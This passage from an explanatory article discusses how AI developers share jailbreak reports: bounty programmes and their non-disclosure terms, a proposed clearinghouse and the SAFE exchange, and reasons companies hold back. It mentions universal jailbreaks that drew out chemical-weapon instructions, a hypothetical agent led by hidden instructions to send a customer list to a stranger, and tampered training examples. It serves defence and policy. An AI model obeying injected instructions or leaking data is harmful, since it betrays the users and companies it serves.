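People who don't work for a member company have fewer options. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't see the criteria the company uses to grade their findings.

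These agreements can stop a report from reaching other companies. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on two companies' models and reports it to one company, the agreement doesn't clearly allow the researcher to tell the other. The second company's users may then stay exposed to an attack that the first company has already blocked.

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, which may discourage some of the people most able to find jailbreaks. It is also forming a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours.

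Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both want companies to pay more attention to outside testers, and FAR.AI is paid for such testing, but the companies' published rules support much of what the two say.

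### What remains a proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would include many more organisations. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-led group of more than 120 technology organisations, announced it on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, warn any affected organisation and analyse the causes together. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to reuse. When it was announced, SAFE consisted of draft principles and an open request for proposals.

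SAFE is mainly about AI agents, and near misses may be its most useful material. Suppose hidden instructions lead a company's agent to try to send a customer list to a stranger, but the attempt fails because the agent lacks permission. The company has no loss to report and little reason to publicise the attempt, but another company whose agent has that permission would benefit from hearing about it.

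Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time. Everyone would keep the report secret for a limited period while the developers fixed their models. The researcher could then publish it and collect a bounty that the developers jointly funded. Longpre et al. (2025) had already argued for coordinated disclosure of flaws in AI systems.

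The model for sharing attack reports is the CERT Coordination Center, which has received reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988 and coordinates repairs among the companies affected. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. The tool can speed up repairs only if AI developers respond to the reports.

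In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), however, the Forum's executive director told a US House of Representatives committee that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than starting new ones. That is reasonable for the Forum's six members, who already have a channel they trust. It would help independent researchers and smaller companies less, because they can't use that channel, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

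### How much sharing could prevent

The attack-days example gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. In it, a developer that detected half of 12 attacks a year had a total of 270, with detected attacks lasting five days and the others 40 on average. Suppose that a second developer faces the same attacks and also detects half, independently of the first. If they share every discovery at once, each will know about 75 per cent of the attacks, and its total falls to

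$$12\,[\,0.75\times5+0.25\times40\,]=165$$

attack-days. With six developers that share everything, the total would be about 67. But if only half the attacks work on both models, two developers that share get down to about 218 each instead of 165. The gain is also smaller if developers use similar classifiers and therefore miss the same attacks.

If one company repairs a jailbreak without sharing the report, attackers can move to a rival's model, and the total harm may hardly change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the overall security of AI systems depends heavily on the weakest models that attackers can reach. By that reasoning, a company that wants to prevent more than the harm done through its own products should help its rivals.

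However, the companies with the models most vulnerable to attack may not be in the group that shares reports. The maker of Grok 4.5, which did worst in FAR.AI's tests, is not one of the Forum's six members. Techzine points out that developers in China may also have little interest in American standards.

### Why companies hold back

The most obvious danger is a leak. A jailbreak report is most useful to other developers before they fix their models, which is also when it is most useful to criminals. If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with five recipients and 70 per cent with 120. A large exchange should therefore send the details only to developers whose models have the weakness, and send everyone else a general warning.

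Companies also worry about the law. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave have warned that a written record of a model's risks could help people who sue its developer for negligence. This gives companies a reason to ignore reports, since one that never acknowledges a report may look safer in court than one that studies it carefully. Competition law is another concern, because rivals that exchange technical information can seem to be colluding. The Forum designed its channel to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property, but Meserole still asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share. He also wanted the government to explain when it might have to disclose information that companies give it voluntarily.

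A third reason is competition. A company that reports a weakness in its own model shows its rivals where it is behind, and one that shares an attack it spent heavily to discover benefits companies that spent nothing. The Forum's rules on permitted use reduce the first problem but not the second. A joint bounty fund would spread some of the cost.

A company may not be able to use another company's fix, even if it wants to, because models differ in their internal activity and a filter that suits a coding assistant may block too much in a chatbot for schools. It is usually better to share the attack itself, with an explanation of how it works and some harmless requests that look similar. Each company can then generate variants and retrain its own guard. It should check the examples first, in case someone has tampered with them as in *Rapid Poison*.

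### What the evidence shows so far

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether sharing attack reports speeds up repairs or prevents repeat attacks on AI models. The Forum reports that its first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures for reports shared, repair times or attacks blocked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked it to publish how much members use the channel.

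One result suggests that membership alone isn't enough to prevent universal jailbreaks. In July 2026, 16 months after Google DeepMind and the other members signed the agreement, FAR.AI used mostly public techniques to find universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Google could have read about most of these techniques without any agreement, so the difference probably depends more on what companies build than on what they know. The test doesn't show how much weaker Gemini would have been without the agreement.

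Software security offers a partial precedent, since competing companies have handled secret reports through a third party, the CERT Coordination Center, for decades. It is harder to define when a jailbreak has been repaired than when faulty code has, because close variants of the jailbreak may still work. The period of secrecy, usually a few months in software, could be much shorter for hosted models because developers can update them for everyone at once. If a guard takes a day or two to retrain, a few weeks should leave time for testing, and a shorter period also leaves less time for a leak.

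A clearinghouse could measure the effect directly by recording when each developer receives a report, when it deploys a repair, and whether reworded versions of the attack still work a month later. Comparing developers that received a report early with those that received it late would show how much time sharing saves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish repair times for each model, which would also make it harder for a company to ignore a report.
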